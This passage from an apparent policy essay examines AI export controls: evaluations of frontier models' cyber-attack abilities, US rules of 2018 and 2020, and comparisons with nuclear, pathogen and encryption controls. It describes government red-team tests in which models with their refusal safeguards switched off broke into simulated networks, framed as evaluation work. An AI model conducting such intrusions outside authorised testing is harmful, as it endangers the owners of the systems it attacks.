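But most of the evidence comes from the developer, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Anthropic trained the model partly on public web pages, and the public web contains a lot of writing about security. A model can learn from this material even if nobody set it security exercises, which is why some developers try to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data. It is therefore easier to accept that Anthropic did not aim for this ability than that the ability would have appeared without any security material. To test the second claim, a developer would have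 to train two otherwise identical models, one with the material and one without.

For export controls, the weaker claim is enough. An official reading the project description in advance would have seen plans for a better general assistant and nothing to suggest a hacking tool.

#### The Astra models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several companies' models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. On an early range, a weakly defended company network that took 32 steps to control fully, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's previous best model averaged 16 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level to Mythos Preview, which makes it less likely that Mythos Preview was a special case. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber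 attack tests* reports AISI's view that such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, without explicit training.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models still broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

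*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that both systems are general-purpose language models. AISI gave them only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. A good systems engineer uses much the same methods to diagnose an unexplained server failure.

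The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such requests, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attacks. Some standard Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The results may therefore overstate how well the models would do against a well-defended company. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the test still shows a large difference between successive models from the same developer.

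The cyber range results do not show where the difference came from, because a range measures only whether a model can break in. OpenAI may have trained the Astra models on security work, or their general skills may have been enough. The argument that these abilities emerge as a by-product depends on Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview and AISI's broader judgement, and the range results support it.

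#### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately on tests of unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, were unaffected. They had informed the US government and were withholding their methods.

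The statement does not cover how the models acquired the ability. Both companies test for cryptographic skill before release, but this does not show that they trained the models for it. The finding still matters for project D, the recipe for better theorem proving, because breaking a cipher mathematically means discovering a structure that its designers overlooked, which is ordinary mathematical research apart from its consequences. A recipe that improves a model's mathematics could therefore improve its code-breaking too, although no published experiment has measured how much of one ability carries over to the other.

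Defenders and attackers do the same work with a model until they find a software flaw or a weakness in a cipher, and differ in whether they then report it or exploit it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of companies for defensive work that included penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Similarly, cryptographers trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it.

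### Work that remains separate

Some military software, such as radar target recognition, is so closely tied to its task that it has little use elsewhere. Radar images made from an aircraft are grainy, metal edges shine brightly in them, and a tank can look like a different object after the aircraft moves a few degrees around it. A network trained on ordinary photographs recognises very little in such images.

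In the 1990s, the US military collected a dataset called MSTAR to train systems that recognize targets in radar images. Its best-known part contains images of ten types of ground vehicle, most of them Soviet-made military models. Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, used this part to train a network that correctly identified about 99% of the test images. The network was a variant of the convolutional design then standard for photographs, with fewer adjustable numbers so that it could learn from a small dataset. The method was therefore mostly shared with harmless uses, but the trained model was not, because hardly anyone outside the armed forces needs to distinguish one type of tank from another by radar.

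The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. A real system also has to deal with camouflage, wreckage and unfamiliar ground. This makes specialised work even easier to separate, because the data and field trials needed to make the system reliable are expensive and armed forces do not usually publish them.

Weapon guidance is separable for a different reason. The basic mathematics of steering towards a moving object is decades old and appears in textbooks, but guidance software has to account for how sharply a particular missile can turn, how quickly its fins respond and how noisy its sensors are. Software tuned for one missile would probably make another miss, and it would be useless in a delivery van. Project E combines recognition with a named missile, so both reasons apply to it.

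Expensive specialised software is also easier to control for a commercial reason. As Flynn noted, companies give general AI libraries away because they want everyone to use them, whereas the maker of a specialised system earns money by selling it and has a strong incentive to prevent copying. The government wants to prevent copying too. The owner of a published method like project A's, however, is usually trying to spread it.

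Harmless and sensitive uses are harder to separate in biological design tools. For their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), the research institute RAND Europe and the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience selected 57 leading tools from more than 1,100 for detailed assessment. They placed 13 of the 57 (23%) in the category of greatest concern. The proportion among all the tools is probably lower, because the researchers did not choose the 57 at random, but it is at least about 1%.

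The index is evidence that risk is spread unevenly across AI in biology. A tool that predicts how a mutation would change a virus is more worrying than one that counts cells under a microscope, and specialists can tell the two apart by what they do. A list of concerning tools could therefore be much shorter than a list of all biological AI. But most people who use the concerning tools are probably studying disease or developing vaccines, so singling out those tools would not separate harmful uses from legitimate medicine. Uranium centrifuges also have legitimate users, but far fewer than biological design tools do.

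### How sharing varies by layer

The premise is most accurate for methods. Radar recognition uses a network developed for ordinary photographs, and the protein model uses a design developed for translation. Work on a particular sensor or missile may still produce techniques with no civilian use, so "nearly all methods" would be safer than "all methods". An official who knows that a project uses a transformer, or even a particular improvement to one, can infer almost nothing about whether the project is sensitive. In the earlier formula, P(x | sensitive) is close to P(x).

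A narrow trained model keeps traces of its purpose because its developers had to choose data for one task. If a model can identify ten types of military vehicle by radar and do nothing else, an official can be fairly confident about who wants it. Flynn's reasoning still works well for narrow models whose task is military, but less well for a drug-discovery model, because the same task covers both medicines and poisons.

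A general-purpose model uses a single set of weights for both harmless and sensitive projects, so it no longer quite makes sense to ask whether those projects share methods. The same model that finds a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD also helps a student with an essay. An official can't reduce the burden on the student by describing the model more exactly, because every accurate description fits both uses. But there are few models at the highest level of capability, and their developers are large companies that governments can identify. An official may be able to examine each of these models, which would be impractical for the thousands of papers from a computer-vision conference.

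AI projects differ most in their applications. Guiding a missile and translating a menu have almost nothing in common. In computer security, however, harmful and protective applications involve largely the same steps. Under a rule based on applications, project E would therefore be easy to identify, but a descendant of project D that searches for software flaws would be much harder.

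## One line too broad and one too narrow: US attempts of 2018 and 2020

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has come close to making AI controls that are too broad and too narrow. In November 2018 it published a list of technologies it might control, with eleven AI headings wide enough to cover most of the field. In January 2020 it imposed a control on AI software that was so specific that officials may have written it for a single product. BIS never turned the eleven headings into controls, and the 2020 control almost certainly lapsed after three years.

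### The 2018 notice

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. Section 1758 authorises the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials from several agencies choose the technologies, using both public and classified information. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, what a control would do to its development in the United States, and whether a control would slow its spread abroad. None of these factors helps them write a description of the technology to be controlled. For each technology chosen, the department must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, so even the mildest control would apply to China.

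BIS used the notice to ask for the public's views before drafting any rule, so the notice itself restricted nothing. It listed 14 categories of technology, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight, and divided the AI and machine learning category into eleven headings. The table adds an ordinary product that would fit each heading.

| Heading | Examples BIS gave | An ordinary product that fits |
|---|---|---|
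| Neural networks and deep learning | Brain modelling, time series prediction, classification | A spam filter |
| Evolution and genetic computation | Genetic algorithms, genetic programming | Software that searches for a quieter fan blade |
| Reinforcement learning | None | A controller that learns to heat an office cheaply |
| Computer vision | Object recognition, image understanding | Photo search on a phone |
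| Expert systems | Decision support, teaching systems | A questionnaire that fills in a tax return |
| Speech and audio processing | Speech recognition and production | Dictation software |
| Natural language processing | Machine translation | A grammar checker |
| Planning | Scheduling, game playing | A school timetable program |
| Audio and video manipulation | Voice cloning, deepfakes | Software for dubbing films |
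| AI cloud technologies | None | Computing that a start-up rents by the hour |
| AI chipsets | None | The chip that sharpens a phone's photographs |

Most of these headings name either a method or a kind of data. Only audio and video manipulation comes close to naming an application. "Neural networks and deep learning" alone would cover nearly all of modern AI.

Other parts of the notice were more specific. For instance, the notice listed "flight control algorithms" under hypersonics, where the type of vehicle limits what the phrase can mean. "Planning" had no such limit, so it covered both a chess program and an air force's mission planner.

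BIS described the headings as representative categories and did not propose to control them as they stood. It hoped to find specific technologies within them that it could control effectively without damaging American leadership. It asked how to define such technologies, what criteria to use, and whether a technology's stage of development should matter. It also left the exemption for fundamental research in place.

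The headings were therefore more like a list of places to search than a draft regulation. BIS already had legal authority and a general idea of where the risks lay, but it still needed outsiders to help identify which items within "computer vision" were sensitive.

### The comments

The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, urged BIS to leave AI out altogether. It argued that the vast majority of AI's uses would be civilian. It also argued that restrictions would reduce American firms' sales, leaving them less money for research, and that foreign competitors would take over the lost markets. It added that the listed techniques were not "emerging", because companies had used expert systems since at least the 1980s and work on natural language processing had begun in the 1950s.

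The point about civilian uses is essentially the precision argument applied to lost sales. The point about age is weaker. It shows that "emerging" was a poor label for the headings, but an old field can still produce something new and sensitive. Machine translation was more than 60 years old when its researchers introduced the transformer.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a digital rights advocacy group, compared controls on openly available AI to export controls on electricity. Phones, thermostats and music services already used machine learning. The group also warned that, under the deemed-export rule, companies and universities would need cumbersome procedures to separate American from foreign staff.

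It went further towards answering BIS's request for criteria. It suggested asking whether a technology is already mainstream or publicly available, who else has it, whether international cooperation would serve American interests, and how much a control would restrict research at home. Its example was DJI, a Chinese company that dominates the drone market and has combined computer vision with flight control and other skills. It argued that export controls in that area would mainly cut American firms off from partners who might be ahead of them.

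These questions are sensible but overlap heavily with the factors already in the statute. They could help an official reject a bad control but would not help much in describing a good one. The group's experience also suggests that fixing a broad description is slow. A few years earlier, it and many others had asked BIS to narrow a planned control on network intrusion tools so that it would not obstruct people who defend networks, and agreeing on exemptions took three years.

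Four associations representing most major American research universities and medical schools also responded. In their memorandum, the Association of American Universities' *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies ANPRM* (2018), they warned that new rules "may heavily impact our institutions" and asked for at least 60 days to comment instead of 30, since the deadline fell in the last busy weeks of the year. The memorandum shows that universities were worried, but it contains no argument about how BIS had drawn its categories.

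The notice is only a partial test of the claim that broad controls are sweeping, because nobody had to comply with it. The two groups that objected to its substance also generally favoured open technology. Still, BIS itself did not want to use the headings as controls. Its officials had started from AI techniques and produced categories that they would have to narrow before using.

### What became of the list

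BIS did not adopt any of the AI software headings as a control. In *AI Export Controls* (*Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, 2025), Cremean counts only two controls on AI software since the 2018 act: the geospatial rule of 2020 and a 2025 control on the weights of advanced models. The 2025 control was part of a set of regulations that BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Cremean attributes the agencies' restraint to the likelihood that many software controls would be ineffective.

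BIS does now control the last two headings, cloud technologies and chipsets, to some extent through the chip rules described earlier. Inspectors can measure a chip's speed, but they have no comparable measurement for reinforcement learning.

The British government had a similar problem when it defined AI for its investment screening rules. It narrowed the definition to specific applications, as described in the discussion of application-based criteria.

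### The geospatial software rule

On 6 January 2020 BIS began to control one kind of AI software under entry 0D521. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) used an older procedure instead of section 1758. That procedure, dating from 2012, allows temporary controls on items that are not yet listed but could provide a significant military or intelligence advantage. The rule took effect immediately, and BIS invited comments afterwards. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only exception was for US government agencies.

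Geospatial imagery means pictures, usually from satellites or aircraft, that are tied to positions on the ground. A point cloud is a set of points with coordinates, such as a laser scanner produces. The entry covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse such data. The software also had to do all of the following:

1. Provide a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce "positive" samples that show the object and "negative" samples that do not.
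2. Make the positive samples more alike by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train the network on the samples to detect the object.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in other images, by matching its rotational pattern with that of the positive samples.

Suppose an analyst wants to find fuel trucks and marks some trucks and some patches of empty road. The software rotates the images of the trucks to face the same way, makes them the same size and evens out their colours. It then trains the network and searches a new image for trucks. Rotation matters because a truck seen from above can point in any direction, whereas in a photograph from the street its wheels are nearly always at the bottom.

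None of these steps was unusual in 2020. The danger presumably came from combining them, which would let someone with no programming skill train a computer to find a new kind of target.

The four conditions could well be one product's list of features with the name removed. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Amends Regulations Governing Export and Reexport of Geospatial Imaging Software* (2020), the software had apparently been in the residual class, EAR99, until a request for an official classification led the government to review it. Temporary entries like this one may identify an item by model number or by a broader description that does not name a company.

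Lawyers described the rule quite differently. *Recently Released Export Control Signals BIS Intent to Narrowly Control Emerging Tech* (Export Compliance Daily, 2020) reported the law firm Paul Hastings's view that BIS might be planning a "targeted and restrained approach" that would capture only slivers of technology. *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* (Braverman and Wong, 2020) warned that a company could break the law just by giving some of its own foreign employees access. Both views were reasonable, because the rule covered very few products but restricted them almost everywhere.

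### Escaping the four conditions

Since the software had to meet every condition, its maker could leave the entry by changing any one of them.

The easiest change was probably to remove the marking tool from the interface and let customers load a file of labels they had made in another program. The maker could also easily avoid standardising the samples. Engineers often train a network on many randomly rotated copies of each sample, so that it learns to recognise a truck at any angle, instead of turning every truck to face the same way. This increases the variation between samples, whereas the entry describes software that reduces it.

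The maker could also replace the convolutional network with an image transformer like the one Dosovitskiy and colleagues described the same year BIS issued the rule. Or the maker could keep the network but have it mark objects directly, without matching rotational patterns.

After any of these changes, the product could still find fuel trucks from above. A company could even train the network itself and export only the finished detector, which a foreign army might well prefer to buy. The entry would not have covered that detector, because it applied to software for training a network.

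The weakness is a general one. Let c₁ to c₄ be what the maker would lose, in money or performance, by dropping each of the four features. The cost of escaping the entry is then

min(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄)

Adding another condition to spare harmless products cannot raise this minimum and may lower it, so it never makes the entry harder to escape and often makes it easier. Redesigning software takes time, and some customers may want the original version, so the entry had some value when it took effect. But a company that needed a licence for nearly every foreign sale had a good reason to redesign.

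The entry was not necessarily precise either, because none of its conditions concerned the user or the purpose. TechTarget's *US restricts exports of geospatial AI software* describes Slingshot Aerospace, a start-up that had a $6 million contract from the US Air Force and had also trained networks to find water and debris in aerial and satellite images after natural disasters. It is unclear whether its software met all four conditions, but a relief agency and an air force could plainly want the same tool. A real narrow rule can therefore have poor coverage without reaching the 80% precision of the hypothetical one.

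### Three years of waiting for Wassenaar

This kind of temporary control lasts one year. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that BIS may extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the same control to the relevant international group. BIS may extend it further only if the Under Secretary who heads BIS determines that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. BIS must publish every extension.

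The US government sent its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. The members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, so BIS (2021) extended the control for a second year. In 2021 the members held only limited discussions and made too little progress on the proposal, so BIS extended the control again, to 6 January 2023. The Arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 probably made agreement harder.

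The control almost certainly ended on 6 January 2023. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table of these temporary entries, still listed the geospatial software in June 2026, but it gives that date as when the software becomes EAR99, unless BIS has reissued the control or moved the software to another entry. A further extension would have required an amendment, and the last one listed is from January 2022.

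The geospatial rule's continued presence in the regulations is weak evidence that it is still in force, because the same table still lists an epoxy for hiding components from X-rays, even though its expiry date passed in November 2016. Cremean nevertheless counts the geospatial rule among existing controls, perhaps because it still appears in the regulations.

If the control did lapse, the software has been back in the residual class since then. Even while the control lasted, allied countries had not adopted it, so a foreign buyer could look for similar software from companies in those countries.

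### Neural computers

A much older US entry, 4A004, covers three unusual kinds of computer: systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers, although it sounds as if it should cover all of AI. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list, which uses the same numbering as the American one, still names the same three.

Control lists define a neural computer as a device that mimics the behaviour of one or more neurons. Its hardware must be able to change the strength and number of the connections between its components in response to earlier data.

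The neural networks in ordinary AI are software. When a graphics chip trains a language model, the chip's wiring stays the same, and the "connections" are numbers in its memory. The chips behind today's AI are therefore not neural computers in the legal sense. An experimental brain-like chip that altered its own connections might qualify, even if it struggled to recognize handwritten digits.

The entry has no minimum speed or size that would exclude such a toy. BIS's entry for general computers does have a performance threshold, which officials can raise as ordinary machines improve.

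The neural-computer entry presumably causes little trouble because so few people make the hardware it describes. If brain-like chips became the usual way to run AI, the same definition would cover a large part of the computer industry without anyone amending it. How much a definition covers can depend on which designs succeed after officials write it.

### The five projects under both rules

The table compares the 2018 headings, as if BIS had adopted them word for word as entries, with the 2020 rule while it was in force.

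| Project | Covered by the 2018 headings? | Covered by 0D521? |
|---|---|---|
| A: faster attention | Yes: neural networks | No: not designed for geospatial imagery |
| B: vehicle re-identification | Yes: neural networks, computer vision | Probably not: unlikely to have all four features |
| C: protein design | Yes: neural networks, and probably biotechnology | No: not designed for geospatial imagery |
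| D: theorem proving | Yes: neural networks, reinforcement learning | No: not designed for geospatial imagery |
| E: missile target recognition | Yes: neural networks, computer vision | No: does not let a user train a detector |

The headings would cover all five projects. If only E is sensitive, their precision is 20%, and if B, C and D are sensitive too, it is 80%. These percentages depend entirely on the choice of examples, but in either case the headings do not separate E from A. Existing controls probably cover E already, so the headings would mainly affect the unpublished work of the other four teams.

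The 2020 rule would probably have missed all five projects. Project B comes closest to being covered, since it uses aerial images and looks for vehicles. Its team might have met the conditions by accident if it had turned its research into a product. For example, a start-up might have given traffic planners a convenient tool for marking cars, standardised the samples and trained a convolutional network to find similar vehicles by their rotation. In 2021 the start-up could have needed a licence to sell this tool to the city of Lyon, while a competitor selling a transformer-based version to a foreign police force would not have needed one under this entry.

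### When a narrow entry is worth having

The 2020 rule was a poor way to control military image analysis in general, but BIS may never have intended it for that. An entry that covered one product was appropriate if officials only wanted to restrict exports of a worrying product for a few years while they sought agreement from allies.

Counting projects can also make such an entry look worse than it is. If one of the 200 sensitive projects in the earlier example could do as much harm as the other 199 together, an entry limited to that project would cover only 0.5% of the sensitive projects but 50% of the potential harm.

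Cremean argues that lists suit AI only if their entries are narrow, have short-term goals, and cover technologies whose military uses outweigh their civilian ones. Cremean gives geospatial analysis as a good example. Software that could locate any American military asset in the world would be extremely dangerous combined with long-range missiles, and Cremean considers its civilian value small by comparison.

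That is a strong argument for controlling software with that ability, but the four conditions in the 2020 rule described something much more ordinary. BIS gave vehicles and houses as examples of objects. Cremean also mentions civilian uses of geospatial intelligence, including environmental monitoring, urban planning and disaster response.

Cremean's own tests for a control are more useful than the example. They include whether other countries will cooperate, and whether adversaries can get a comparable product elsewhere or build one from open-source software. If a control is unlikely to work because the product is already widely available, Cremean thinks the United States should instead sell the product abroad and try to dominate the market.

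The geospatial rule does badly on these tests. Wassenaar had not adopted it after two years of American effort, and by 2020 researchers had published many convolutional networks for detecting objects. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* (2020) encouraged machine-learning specialists to comment on these matters, including foreign availability and the rule's definitions.

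A narrow entry also has to be hard to escape, so a product that fails any of its conditions should no longer give the buyer the dangerous ability. JASON's small, precise, low-power clock passes this test. Software that identifies particular types of tank in radar images might also pass, since a version that could no longer identify them would be useless to an army. But that condition describes the software's task, while the technical conditions in 0D521 described only one of several ways engineers could do a task.

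In AI, even a well-chosen entry may quickly become obsolete, so an expiry date is useful. BIS had to justify the geospatial rule every year or let it expire, but the neural-computer entry has no expiry date and is still on the list.

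## Why narrow controls work better for nuclear material and pathogens than for encryption

Developers could easily escape the geospatial rule by switching to another technique and still sell software that found fuel trucks. An engineer building a uranium enrichment plant has fewer options, because the gas inside corrodes many metals and only a few kinds of valve can withstand it. Comparing nuclear material, pathogens and encryption helps to explain why narrow controls suit some technologies better than others, and where AI fits among them.

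### Distinguishability and integration

Almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the dual-use label alone predicts little. In *Dual Use Deception* (*International Organization*, 2023), Vaynman and Volpe propose two more informative properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It is high when the military and civilian versions look different, are made differently, appear in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

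Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. Long-range rockets have low integration because they launch satellites and warheads but do little else. The idea comes from economic research on general-purpose technologies.

Vaynman and Volpe use these properties to explain why states agree on arms control treaties for some weapons but not others. If a weapon is hard to distinguish from a civilian product, each side needs close inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is also highly integrated, inspectors will see a lot that has nothing to do with the treaty, so states refuse to let them in.

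| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few obstacles (long-range rockets since 1970) | Treaties with few or no inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Low distinguishability** | Treaties with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" with almost no working treaties (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. They rated 23 cases as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. The result is suspiciously tidy, and the ratings required a lot of judgement.

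The history of rockets is more persuasive than the count because it shows what happened as one technology's military and civilian uses became easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. American negotiators therefore wanted to inspect both missile and space sites as part of a proposed missile freeze, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Relations between them had also changed, so the clearer distinction was probably only part of the reason.

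Distinguishability and integration matter for control lists too, even though an official writing one does not have to inspect a rival's factories. Low distinguishability makes it hard to describe the military version of a product without also describing the civilian one, and high integration makes it expensive to restrict both. A list can therefore work for a technology with low distinguishability if few people use it.

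### Nuclear material

Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology low on distinguishability, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Most power stations need 3% to 5%, and weapons typically need about 90%. A plant that has reached 4% has already done roughly two-thirds of the separation work needed for 90%, since it has removed most of the unwanted uranium by then.

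Nuclear technology is controllable because it is little integrated into the wider economy. Its main uses are generating electricity and deterring enemies, and both are expensive. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either in quantity requires a large plant with specialised equipment. Requiring licences for that equipment therefore burdens few other businesses.

Governments rely on inspections to find out what a plant's uranium is for. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but lets them produce nuclear material, as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency can check that they use it peacefully. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their worry was limited to nuclear technology. Inspectors in an enrichment plant learn very little about a country's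 tanks or aircraft.

Because uranium is a physical substance, inspectors can also weigh what goes into a plant and what comes out, and investigate if some is missing. This check would not detect someone copying software, because the original stays where it was.

### Pathogens

Biology became much more widely used after the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953. Vaynman and Volpe place it in the dead zone from that year on, and the international treaty against biological weapons has no verification system. The United States nevertheless managed to set narrow controls within biology by focusing on a few organisms that hardly anyone works with.

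The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied to research that the government funded or conducted. It listed 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and botulinum toxin, and seven types of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, or recreating an extinct one. A project needed extra review only if it involved both a listed agent or toxin and a listed type of experiment. It counted as "dual use research of concern" only if reviewers also judged that somebody could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm.

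For example, a laboratory that measured how long anthrax spores survive in ordinary soil would be working with a listed agent but not doing a listed experiment. If it tried to make the bacterium resistant to an antibiotic, it would meet both conditions. Most biologists could see in a few minutes that the policy did not apply to them.

The drawback was poor coverage. Making a coronavirus more transmissible was a listed type of experiment, but no coronavirus was among the 15 listed agents. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the pandemic strengthened critics' case for covering more viruses, since Covid had caused a global catastrophe despite killing only a tiny fraction of the people it infected.

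The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) widened both lists. It covered:

- all the agents and toxins that the government already regulated as especially dangerous ("select agents")
- all pathogens in Risk Group 4, the most dangerous class in a widely used American classification
- most pathogens in Risk Group 3, though not HIV or the tuberculosis bacterium.

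The number of experimental outcomes rose from seven to nine. Officials defined a second category, with four outcomes of its own, by what a pathogen could do instead of by its name. It covered any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill, including any that became this dangerous only through the experiment. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance.

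The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the president signed an executive order one day earlier requiring a replacement within 120 days and an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives pathogens dangerous new properties. The White House missed that deadline, and the new policy did not appear until July 2026.

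The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Its seven outcomes are nearly the same as in 2012, but they now apply to any biological agent. A requirement that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences" narrows the policy. The government will not fund research that meets this definition, and an independent body must review research that might meet it.

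Lipsitch was less happy with this version. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that he thought the results could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". The projects that the government had already paused under the executive order suggest that "too restrictive" is a real danger. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on a Chinese news site, says that there were 40 such projects and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium off its list. Agencies had until about mid-November 2026 to publish guidance. NIH, the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that paused projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements.

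The record in biology therefore only partly supports narrow lists. The 2012 lists were clear and affected few laboratories, but there is no good measure of how much misuse they prevented. Within 14 years, the government had dropped the list of agents in order to improve coverage.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the simplest kind, the sender and the receiver share a secret key, a string of n binary digits, or bits. An eavesdropper who cannot find a flaw in the method has to try the 2ⁿ possible keys one by one. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would need about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, more than two years for 56 bits, and about 10²² years for 128 bits.

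New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* explains that until 1996 the United States classified encryption tools as munitions and limited the key length that companies could export. The limit for ordinary commercial software was generally 40 bits. Key length was in some respects an excellent technical criterion, because it was a single number that anyone could check and it roughly measured what the intelligence agencies cared about.

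The government argued that strong encryption abroad would hide the communications of hostile states, terrorists and criminals. Software companies replied that foreign customers would buy from foreign competitors instead. Export controls also affected Americans, because a company that did not want to maintain two versions of a product might sell the weaker one everywhere. The losses to intelligence and to business were hard to compare, because intelligence agencies could not publish what they would lose and companies could only estimate their lost sales.

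#### The 1996 bargain

In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let an authorised third party unlock a user's messages. They could export products that already had key recovery, with keys of any length, after a single review. The administration hoped to keep access to messages while promoting online commerce and helping American companies compete.

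The Clinton administration's 1996 executive order let the Commerce Secretary consider foreign encryption products but did not require the Secretary to approve a licence because of them. The administration was not conceding that the controls were pointless because encryption was also available abroad.

#### The end of the key-length limit

Key recovery failed. By 1997, according to New America, there was overwhelming evidence against such schemes. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days, so the permitted key length no longer protected a bank against a thief who could afford such a machine.

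That year the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* also gives a limit of 1,024 bits for asymmetric encryption, which uses separate keys for encrypting and decrypting and needs longer keys for the same security. Officials were starting to replace technical limits with a list of trusted customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, stronger products could go to certain users, such as insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms.

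Congress was meanwhile considering a bill to promote strong encryption, which five committees had worked on. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would allow keys of any length without requiring key recovery, with some exceptions. The Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* found that industry seemed satisfied, although privacy groups still worried about surveillance. Some controls remained, including technical reviews and restrictions on countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

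The controls also left security weaknesses that outlasted them. Many websites and browsers continued to support the weak "export" versions of encryption long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using those versions.

Key length gave encryption controls a clearer technical threshold than pathogen controls had, but it did not separate harmful users from harmless ones. Banks and spies both need long keys to keep others from reading their data. The length needed for security also grew as computers became faster, so fixed limits became outdated. Export limits on fast computers had the same problem.

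### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone, because military AI will look like civilian AI and both will be widespread. They think states might do better to regulate behaviour than to limit capabilities, although states could then respond only after the damage was done.

However, AI is not one of their 29 cases. They excluded technologies that only support or improve weapons, a group that arguably includes both AI and encryption. They also treat AI as a single technology, although its layers differ.

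| Part of AI work | Closest case | What they share | How they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Encryption | Harmless users need them too, and copying is free | Methods have no equivalent of key length |
| Biological design models | Pathogens | Specialists can identify the riskier tools | A laboratory can lock up a virus but not a published model |
| General-purpose models | Nuclear material to make, encryption to use | Few can afford to make the best ones, but many want to use them | A thief can copy the finished product |
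| Advanced AI chips | Nuclear equipment | They are physical, and few firms can make them | They have far more civilian buyers |

The faster attention algorithm (project A), the vehicle tracking in project B, and the theorem-proving recipe (project D) most resemble encryption. The missile software (project E) is easier to distinguish.

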